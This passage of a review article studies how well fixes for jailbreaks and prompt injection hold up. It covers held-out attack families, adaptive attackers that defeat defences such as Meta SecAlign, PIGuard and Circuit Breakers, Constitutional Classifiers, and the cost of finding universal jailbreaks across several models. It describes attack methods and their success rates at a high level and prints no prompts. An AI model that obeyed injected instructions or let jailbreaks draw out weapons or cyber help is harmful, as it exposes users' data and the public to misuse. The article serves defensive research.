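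Their explanation is that jailbreak prompts differ a lot from each other, while the harmful answers have much in common. Adding a jailbreak to a harmful question moved it away from the plain version in the model's activations, which would make the jailbroken question hard to recognize from plain examples. The answers to different harmful questions stayed close together. These answers also shared stock phrases and practical steps, so training against some made others less likely too.

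The term "unlearning" may be too strong. Safe Unlearning made the model far less likely to write harmful answers, but this doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The method also worked less well when the same request could lead to many kinds of harm, as with disinformation, or when the harm depended on context. It also made models refuse some harmless questions that were worded to look suspicious, 29.6% of them for Llama but only 7.2% for Mistral.

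Unlearning also differs from a normal response to a disclosure, because the developer would largely ignore the reported prompt and collect the harmful answers it produced. If the ripple effect holds up in larger models, the answers in a jailbreak report might be more useful than the prompt.

### Leaving out whole families of attack

These experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 2.0 and small Llama and Mistral models, all from 2023 or 2024, so the exact success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Newer studies have improved the test design more than the choice of models. Several leave an entire family of attacks out of training, which better tests what happens when attackers change their method.

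In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small classifier on synthetic prompts to detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The classifier got 100% of the test prompts right when they were a random sample of the same data. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, its accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%.

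The classifier did very badly on some of the types missing from its training data. It caught only 18.2% of attacks disguised with encodings or altered spelling, but every attack of two types it had trained on. Akhi then added 24 examples of two of the missing types to the training data. Accuracy on a subset built to test this rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, while more training data or a larger model made no comparable difference. So a small number of examples was enough to fix the classifier's weakness to a type of attack, but it needed those examples. This fits with Rapid Response, where one example of each strategy helped a lot.

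Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, left whole datasets out of training instead. The study used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts to train probes on the activations of several models, including Qwen 3.5. It measured AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For a Llama model, AUC was 0.996 in ordinary testing but 0.912 when the test dataset was missing from training. For the smallest Qwen model, it fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

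Results for particular attacks varied widely. With one dataset of injection attacks left out of training, the probe on the Llama model still detected 98.9% of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. The probes may have learned the style of each dataset, since a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 96.6% of the time. But Fomin found that removing the most suspicious shortcuts barely changed the result, and seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

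### When a fix weakens the rest of the defence

A fix can also make a detector worse at catching other attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 known harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones. On some models, it missed almost all attacks from one family. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples from that family. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they reset the detector to flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

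| Model | Target family caught, control → fix | Other 11 families caught, control → fix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% → 70.6% | 55.5% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% → 100% | 78.9% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% → 32.4% | 41.7% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.9% → 100% | 55.9% → 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the detector caught every attack from the target family after the fix but missed more attacks from other families. On Mistral, it got slightly worse at catching the target family and missed most of the attacks from other families that it had caught before. Llama 2 was the only model where the fix improved detection with no loss on average.

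A developer who tested only the reported attack would have called the fix a complete success on two of the four models. The losses suggest that developers should rerun their old attacks after every fix, with the false alarm rate held constant. The experiment used one unusual detector and models from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how often fixes cause such losses in deployed classifiers.

### Fixes that do reach unseen attacks

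Other studies report much better results on attacks left out of training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a small number of attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different places in the text. When trained on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks. Training on three types of harmful example raised the average only to 96.6%, so jailbreak examples seem to have added very little. The version trained on plain requests wrongly refused 10.3% of prompts in an over-refusal test.

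*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach for models that accept images as well as text. Its detector, also trained on plain harmful requests, reached an average AUC between 0.97 and 0.98 on six unseen attacks. However, a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, a detector had an AUC of 0.918 for a family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at its chosen threshold. Nearly all of these attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but still fell below that threshold.

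The best result is on a narrow problem, detecting attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector with each of four attack families left out in turn. On average, it caught 99.98% of the missing family's attacks, and it raised no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, which probably makes them easier to recognize than jailbreaks used to get many kinds of harmful content.

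Fixes seem to generalize better when they target something all the attacks share, such as a harmful request, a harmful answer or a single goal, than when they target what a particular attack looks like. This pattern isn't reliable, because Fomin's probes were also trained on plain harmful requests and still missed more than half of one well-known set of such requests. The studies also use different models and attacks, so their scores don't show which method is best.

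Training on more varied jailbreaks may also help. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and then check whether it is safe to give. The model resisted two unseen methods, TAP and ReNeLLM, better after training on several kinds of jailbreak than after training on one collection. But these methods may not have been very new to the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts attacks into seven types by how they work. It groups TAP with PAIR, and ReNeLLM with a persuasion attack called PAP. The more varied training data included both PAIR and PAP, so by this classification the model had already trained on both types of attack, and the result is closer to a test on variants than it first appears.

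### What a fixed set of attacks can measure

All the tests of classifiers and detectors in this section are static. (Zhang and colleagues did let some of their attacks optimize prompts against the models after unlearning.) Static tests are good for comparisons because only the defence changes. This let Akhi trace an improvement to 24 training examples, which would have been much harder if an attacker had kept inventing new methods.

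They are also better at showing that a fix fails than that it works. An attacker can always reuse an attack from the test, so given the same requests, number of tries and safeguards,

ASR of the best possible attack ≥ ASR of the best attack in the test

A capable attacker can therefore do at least as well as the best attack in the test. A variant that still works on 20% of requests shows a real gap in the fix, but an untested attack might succeed even if every tested variant fails. The same caution applies to the 93.6% cut in Rapid Response, since attackers who could see which variants the classifier blocked would choose different ones.

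How informative the minimum is depends on the attacks. Xu and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks still rely on human-designed strategies and recycle fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. A test built from such attacks may make a defence look stronger than it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes at least one attack from each of eight categories, based on how the attacks work, to widen coverage. It also keeps the list of attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but the attacks still aren't adapted to the defence.

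Fomin warns that a detector can do well on unseen datasets and still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Tehabsim and colleagues assume an attacker who only reuses published jailbreaks. Static tests also can't measure how much work it takes to find a new attack, because the attacks are chosen before the test begins.

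## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the fix

A static test uses attacks chosen before the fix existed. Real attackers can find out what the developer blocked, try something else and keep whatever gets through. When researchers let attackers adapt in this way, fixes that had stopped nearly all the known attacks often stopped few others. A few safeguards held up much better, mostly by making a successful attack take a lot of work.

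### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first learned this with image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Tiny changes to an image could make a classifier give the wrong label. One fix was to compute many altered images in advance and train the classifier to label them correctly. This helped with those images, but an attacker could compute new alterations that fooled the retrained classifier. Adding a separate detector for altered images didn't solve the problem either, because attackers could fool both at once.

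It worked better to put the attacker inside the training loop. At each step, an algorithm searches for the alteration that most confuses the classifier in its current state, and the classifier then trains on that alteration. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for an alteration. L measures how wrong the classifier is, and S is the set of alterations that the attacker may use. This training gave real robustness, but only against alterations in S. A classifier that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail on a rotated picture.

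Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on language models has overlooked this history. Most developers test their defences on old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack algorithm that they haven't adjusted to the defence. Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers. Algorithms that need little compute find attacks on image classifiers far better than people can, but the algorithms for attacking language models are slow and unreliable, and human experts often do better. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model. S is also much harder to define for text, because a request can be reworded in endless ways.

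### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attempts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose more. One version also trains the attacking model as it runs. Another has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, with at most 800 queries to the target per test scenario.

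The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. The new attacks succeeded in over 90% of cases against most of the 12. Only two of the 12 tests used jailbreaks, and the other ten used prompt injection, which succeeds if the model follows hidden instructions.

Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks or harmful behaviour, so they are the closest to a targeted fix. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. They reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent uses tools such as email, succeeded 2% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, an older defence of the same kind.

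The third was Circuit Breakers, the method that nearly stopped handwritten jailbreaks in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Nasr and colleagues got past it on 100% of the harmful requests they tried. This weakens the case for fixes that target the harmful answer instead of the prompt. Such fixes may generalize better across existing jailbreaks but still fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

Filters did slightly better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, at least three of which are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The table shows the results for each filter when placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Meta SecAlign and its base model for comparison. ASR is the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

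| System | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no filter | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
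| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

(The 5% for Meta SecAlign comes from Nasr and colleagues' own run on a subset of AgentDojo.)

PIGuard was the most robust filter, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of filter. Adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no filter, which was less often than against Gemini behind three of the four filters. The fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 0% of the time, so a static test would have missed this vulnerability.

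Later studies found similar gaps. *SecOPD* (2026) retested Meta SecAlign on a different benchmark, training a separate attacker against each model. The fine-tuning had cut the static ASR from 99.4% to 28.9%, but the trained attacker still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 97.9% against the undefended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found adaptive ASRs of up to 50.0% for defences with low static ASRs. One reason it gives is that adversarial training examples cover too few attack strategies. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard again stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attackers got past most defences that had done well in the static test.

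*SecOPD* also reports a more hopeful result. Its proposed training method, in which a model learns from its own responses, held the trained attacker to 9.0%. That is a large improvement in an adaptive test, but the test covered only one kind of attacker, and a different one might do better.

*RAISED* (2026) shows why this caution is reasonable. It tested its own defence against prompt injection with an adaptive attack, which failed. The paper reports that the attacking program received no signal about which attempts were better than others, so it could not learn from them. It therefore does not count the failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

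### More than 500 human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges paired a model with a task, and some included a defence that participants didn't know about. Participants could watch the agent work and try again as often as they liked. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

People succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counts as a success for them if anyone in a large group managed it. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

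Most individual submissions failed, and the defences affected success rates inconsistently. On one task, a defence called MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another task, submissions against five of the six models succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter on than off. For one of those models, 23.8% succeeded with it on and 9.3% with it off. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. They may have learned from the undefended version of the task, or more skilled people may have happened to attempt the defended one. Either way, these rates are a poor measure of how much work each defence added.

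### How far these results carry over

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure all the resources the attacks used. Their search attack also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. A real service may return only a refusal, which gives an attacker much less information, and it may ban an account that keeps triggering the filter.

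The large budget seems to be the less serious limitation. No median in the table is above 46 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The feedback probably mattered more for the filters, but it can't explain the result for Meta SecAlign, which has no separate filter to give a score.

The results may also not carry over directly from prompt injection to jailbreaks. Injection is arguably harder for the attacker, who usually needs the model to take one exact action, while many different harmful answers would count as a successful jailbreak. But an injected instruction can look like an ordinary office request, which makes it harder for a filter to recognize than a request for help with a weapon.

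### Hardening Gemini

Google DeepMind ran a similar test on its own models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against three automated attacks. They first built the attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then switched the defences on. They then built new attacks with each defence already running. These adaptive attacks did at least as well as the original ones in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

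The other eight comparisons don't show that adapting is a mistake. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the attack algorithm a confusing signal without making the model much safer, a problem already known from research on image classifiers. An attacker can try both kinds of attack and keep the better one, so a fair test should use the higher of the two success rates.

Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 against such attacks. The researchers generated many thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses in which the model ignored the injected instruction, and trained the model on the pairs. They did further adversarial training with reinforcement learning. To test whether the training generalized, they included an email tool in the training data but left out a calendar tool. Then they attacked the new model from scratch.

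In the table, ASR is the share of test conversations in which the attack got the model to send out the user's passport number. The query counts show how many queries it took to build the most successful attack.

| Tool and attack | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 | Queries, Gemini 2.0 | Queries, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
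| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | No success |

The average ASR fell from 89% to 42%, so the fine-tuning probably helped. It stopped almost all beam search attacks, which use strings of random-looking text, even with the calendar tool. It was much less effective against the other two attacks, which use ordinary language. TAP, a relative of the PAIR attack, succeeded almost as often as before on the calendar tool. The training data included attacks from all three algorithms, so an attacker with a new method might do better still.

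The fix didn't clearly raise the number of queries either. Of the five comparisons where the attack still worked, the count rose in one, stayed the same in one and fell in three. These counts don't quite measure how much harder the fix made the attacker's task, though, because the attack was usually much less reliable after the fix.

The fix looked far more effective in a static test. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks built for Gemini 2.0, using tools that were not in the fine-tuning data, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's robustness if they had stopped there.

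A warning added after the untrusted text did surprisingly well. On its own, it held TAP's success rate to 10.8% with the calendar tool on Gemini 2.0, and with the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 the rate was 6.2%. But the warning told the model not to reveal the user's private information, which users sometimes want it to share. Shi and colleagues also think the warning probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one action, than it would against more complicated attacks.

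*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a targeted fix in Claude Fable 5.1 more than halved the success of an adaptive search for child-safety violations, compared with Fable 5. But the success rate of single-message persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% to 7.63% in the same update. The fix may not have caused this increase, since the new version was also more willing to answer in general.

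### Starting from what is forbidden

Most of the fixes so far start from a collection of attacks, but Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many prompts and answers on each topic, then trained one classifier on this text to check inputs and another to check outputs. The hope is that a classifier that recognizes forbidden chemistry will block it whatever technique the attacker uses.

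The classifiers' success can't be credited to the constitution alone, because the researchers also translated and reworded the examples, put some into the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six. Many of the best attempts exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that scored points for breadth.

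But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a better version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In a static test on synthetic jailbreaks, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The thousands of hours of failed attacks were against the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate, so a summary that combines the two findings makes the result look better than it was.

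People got further in a public demonstration in February 2025. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage because they could see from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas the operator of a live service could patch them, as in the Rapid Response experiment.

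### Fixing the classifiers

Further testing found two families of attack that the first classifiers handled badly. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. The other disguises the answer so that it looks innocent to a classifier that can't see the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This is in effect a targeted fix, but it targets the cause that the attacks share.

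They then reduced the computation the system needs in two steps. In the first, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe on the model's activations. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one got it to answer all eight.

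| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the number of vulnerabilities per query without increasing over-refusal. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the first generation estimated that they had spent 27 hours on average, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The fix came from asking why the attacks worked, and its results are better than most of those for fixes built from attack examples.

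The final version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak and, according to Anthropic, adds only about 1% to computing costs. But one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is very little data. At the first generation's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if they occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The later tests also differed from the earlier ones in their revised set of questions, higher rewards and different underlying models.

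No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty result shows only that the entrants didn't succeed, and better-equipped attackers may not have entered.

The strongest published break is *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its automated attack produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers in about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. Someone who already has the attack program would pay only the $330, but an ordinary user would probably lose their account long before the 660,000th query. The post doesn't specify which generation of the classifiers the attack beat.

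### The success rate or the price

How much a fix lowers the success rate depends on how many queries the attacker can make. With up to 800 queries per scenario, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 100% of scenarios against Llama 3.3 and 96% against the fine-tuned Meta SecAlign, so the fine-tuning seems to make little difference at that limit. But the median success took 14 queries against Llama and 37 against Meta SecAlign. With a limit of 20 queries, the search would have succeeded in more than half of the scenarios against Llama and fewer than half against Meta SecAlign.

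Some researchers now measure the price directly. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) borrows the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the amount of computation that an attacker needs to break a system. It found that this could differ by about five times between categories of harm on the same model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak, by working through a pool of candidates one at a time. In simplified form,

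expected cost ≈ cost of testing one candidate / share of candidates that work

This helps to explain why patching one jailbreak at a time achieves so little against a patient attacker. Suppose that 50 candidates in a pool of 1,000 work (these numbers are invented). Blocking one of them leaves 49 and raises the expected number of attempts by about 2%. The developer would have to block 45 to raise it tenfold. A fix for a shared cause can block that many at once. The simple formula understates the value of blocking a famous jailbreak, though, because most attackers try the famous ones first.

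How much a fix deters attackers also depends on how much effort the attack took before it. Meta SecAlign made a successful attack take about 2.6 times as many queries, and PIGuard about 3.5 times as many. The exchange classifier increased the time needed for a universal jailbreak by a similar factor, though that figure comes from a single case. Tripling a dozen automated queries adds almost no work for an attacker, but going from 27 hours of skilled work to 100 would put many people off.

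Those hours are also an underestimate, because they come only from people who succeeded. In the 2025 demonstration, participants together spent about 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak. An individual attacker can't know in advance whether they will find one, but in a community that shares its results, everyone can use a jailbreak once one member finds it.

Attackers may also have to accept worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a hard science exam using two jailbreaks of the kind that had beaten the first classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The first jailbreak might be nearly useless to an attacker who needs correct instructions for a long procedure, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak could reduce accuracy less.

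The adaptive tests therefore suggest that fixes mostly change how much effort a successful attack takes. Fixes built from known attacks have usually raised that effort by a small factor from a low starting point, and an attacker with a program and a few hours can still succeed. The classifiers built around forbidden content have raised it enough to stop most of the people who tried, but not the best-equipped ones. In both cases, the success rate falls only among attackers who could manage the original effort but can't or won't make the greater one.

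## What happened to jailbreaks of deployed systems over time

A test with an adaptive attacker measures whether a capable person can get around a fix. Because the researchers choose the attackers and set their budget, it doesn't show what most people do once a company blocks the technique they were using. Records from deployed systems are better evidence of that, but they are harder to interpret because companies often change several safeguards at once and outsiders rarely have an unpatched copy of the same system for comparison.

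### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) studied how quickly a safety classifier goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A classifier trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later.

They also retrained the classifier every week without human help. The current version labelled each new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. Over the nine months, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with both classifiers set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining on the correct labels did no better.

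Self-labelling can only work this well if jailbreaks change slowly. The classifier has to recognize most new jailbreaks before it has trained on them, or it will label them harmless and then train on those wrong labels. The jailbreaks people shared in 2023 therefore seem to have been mostly close variants of older ones.

The method also needed a good start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when each classifier flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

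| Retraining | One week of labelled data at the start | One month of labelled data at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Weekly, on its own labels | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With only a week of labelled data, retraining on its own labels didn't help the classifier and may have made it slightly worse.

The data are less natural than they look, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random to imitate what users might have tried. The chance of drawing prompt i was

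wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where m is the number of prompts on the site that day. For half of the simulated users, on average, the weight w was a prompt's net votes, because novices probably pick whatever is popular. For the other half it was the speed at which the prompt was gaining votes, because experienced users follow trends. The researchers then attached a different harmful request to each draw.

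With 3,000 draws from 76 prompts, each prompt appears about 40 times on average. After a new jailbreak's first week, the classifier had often already trained on the same wording attached to a different request, so part of its success comes from recognizing repeats rather than variants. Recognizing repeats is still useful because many real users copy prompts too, but it makes the classifier look better at generalizing than it may be. The other 900 or so jailbreaks were mostly real posts from Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites.

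Piet and colleagues attribute the drift to patching. Companies train their models to resist known jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks that still work are different ones. That would be displacement, and it is plausible, but votes on a website can also change because fashions shift or a new model comes out. The study didn't separate these causes.

It also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the classifier or didn't try to evade it. The slow drift therefore reflects how jailbreaks changed when nobody was trying to beat this particular defence. Deploying the classifier would give attackers a reason to change their jailbreaks faster.

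The weekly retrained classifier kept up with nine months of gradual change, but a test suggests it might miss most attacks of a different kind. The test used two automated attacks that add optimized text to a request, neither of which appears in the 2023 data. The classifier caught only 10% of the successful attempts from one attack and 14% from the other.

For such cases, the researchers built a monitor that doesn't rely on what a jailbreak looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks. On the 2023 data, it did worse than the retrained classifier, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts.

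The monitor runs only after the model has produced something harmful, so it can't prevent the first successful attack. But it could help a developer learn about a new type of jailbreak sooner and add examples of it to the classifier's training data. A few examples might be enough to help, since they led to a large improvement in both Rapid Response and Akhi's experiment.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

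In 2023, a user could pick a working jailbreak from a public list. The best-defended systems have since become much harder to break. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, could be made to help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed over 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak to break the later one.

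This is the 40-fold difference mentioned earlier. The expert had to invent a method for the later system, which suggests that public techniques no longer worked well enough. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

However, the times don't show how much of the improvement between the two tests came from quickly fixing jailbreaks, because the systems differed in more than their patches. UK AISI doesn't name the systems, so they may not come from the same company. It attributes the wider progress to extra layers of monitoring, better safety training, and more effort by companies to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks.

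Progress has also been uneven. UK AISI usually found it much easier to jailbreak models for requests outside biological misuse, and models sometimes answered malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. Basic, widely available techniques still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

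Users run their own copies of models with downloadable weights, so the developer can't patch those copies or make anyone use a separate classifier.

UK AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. This is compatible with the rise in effort, because if expert testers always succeed eventually, their success rate stays at 100% and better safeguards can change only the time they need. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak tests, says that attackers and defenders evolve together, with more sophisticated attacks appearing as defences improve.

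### Old techniques in new combinations

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, tested how far someone could get without inventing many new techniques. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* breaks jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, taken mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. A program can combine these in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer had put together.

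They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, or cyber. The costs in the table estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
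|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. But the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found. The pairs of model and subject most vulnerable to random attacks were also the most vulnerable to the expert's.

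The researchers mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying the prompts. They expected exact copies to work less well because companies patch widely circulated prompts, but thought the underlying ideas would often still work. They didn't compare the two, so the study doesn't measure how much adaptation helped. The results for Grok and Gemini show that many combinations of well-known ideas still worked, whether or not the companies had blocked the original prompts. Blocking one of Grok 4.5's 63 working combinations would barely lengthen an attacker's search, as in the earlier example with an invented pool of candidates.

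The zeros for Claude and GPT are much better results, but they don't rule out jailbreaks made from the same building blocks. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. In a pool of 100 million, that would be 300,000 jailbreaks. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it describes as especially effective against the strongest models.

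Grok's safeguards improved unevenly between versions. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, but none were in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer's changes seem to have made the model more resistant in biology but not in general.

An attacker can also switch companies. If several models can do the same harmful task, the attacker's cost is

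min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where each c is the cost of jailbreaking one of the models. Using FAR.AI's figures, this is $58. Making Claude or GPT ten times harder to jailbreak wouldn't change it. If Grok became as secure as Claude, it would rise to $278, the cost for Gemini. This is displacement between products, and even a perfect fix by one company can't prevent it.

The minimum makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because the models may not be equally useful. FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. An attacker who needs the most capable model has to pay the price for that model. The dollar figures also leave out the work of building the software, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, notes that some of the successful building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search.

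FAR.AI notes that the two strongest companies had spent more than a year improving several layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It argues that other companies could fix every weakness it found with methods already used elsewhere.

### A fix after every round

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations in the week of 13 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its pre-release tests, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, apparently without making the model less capable.

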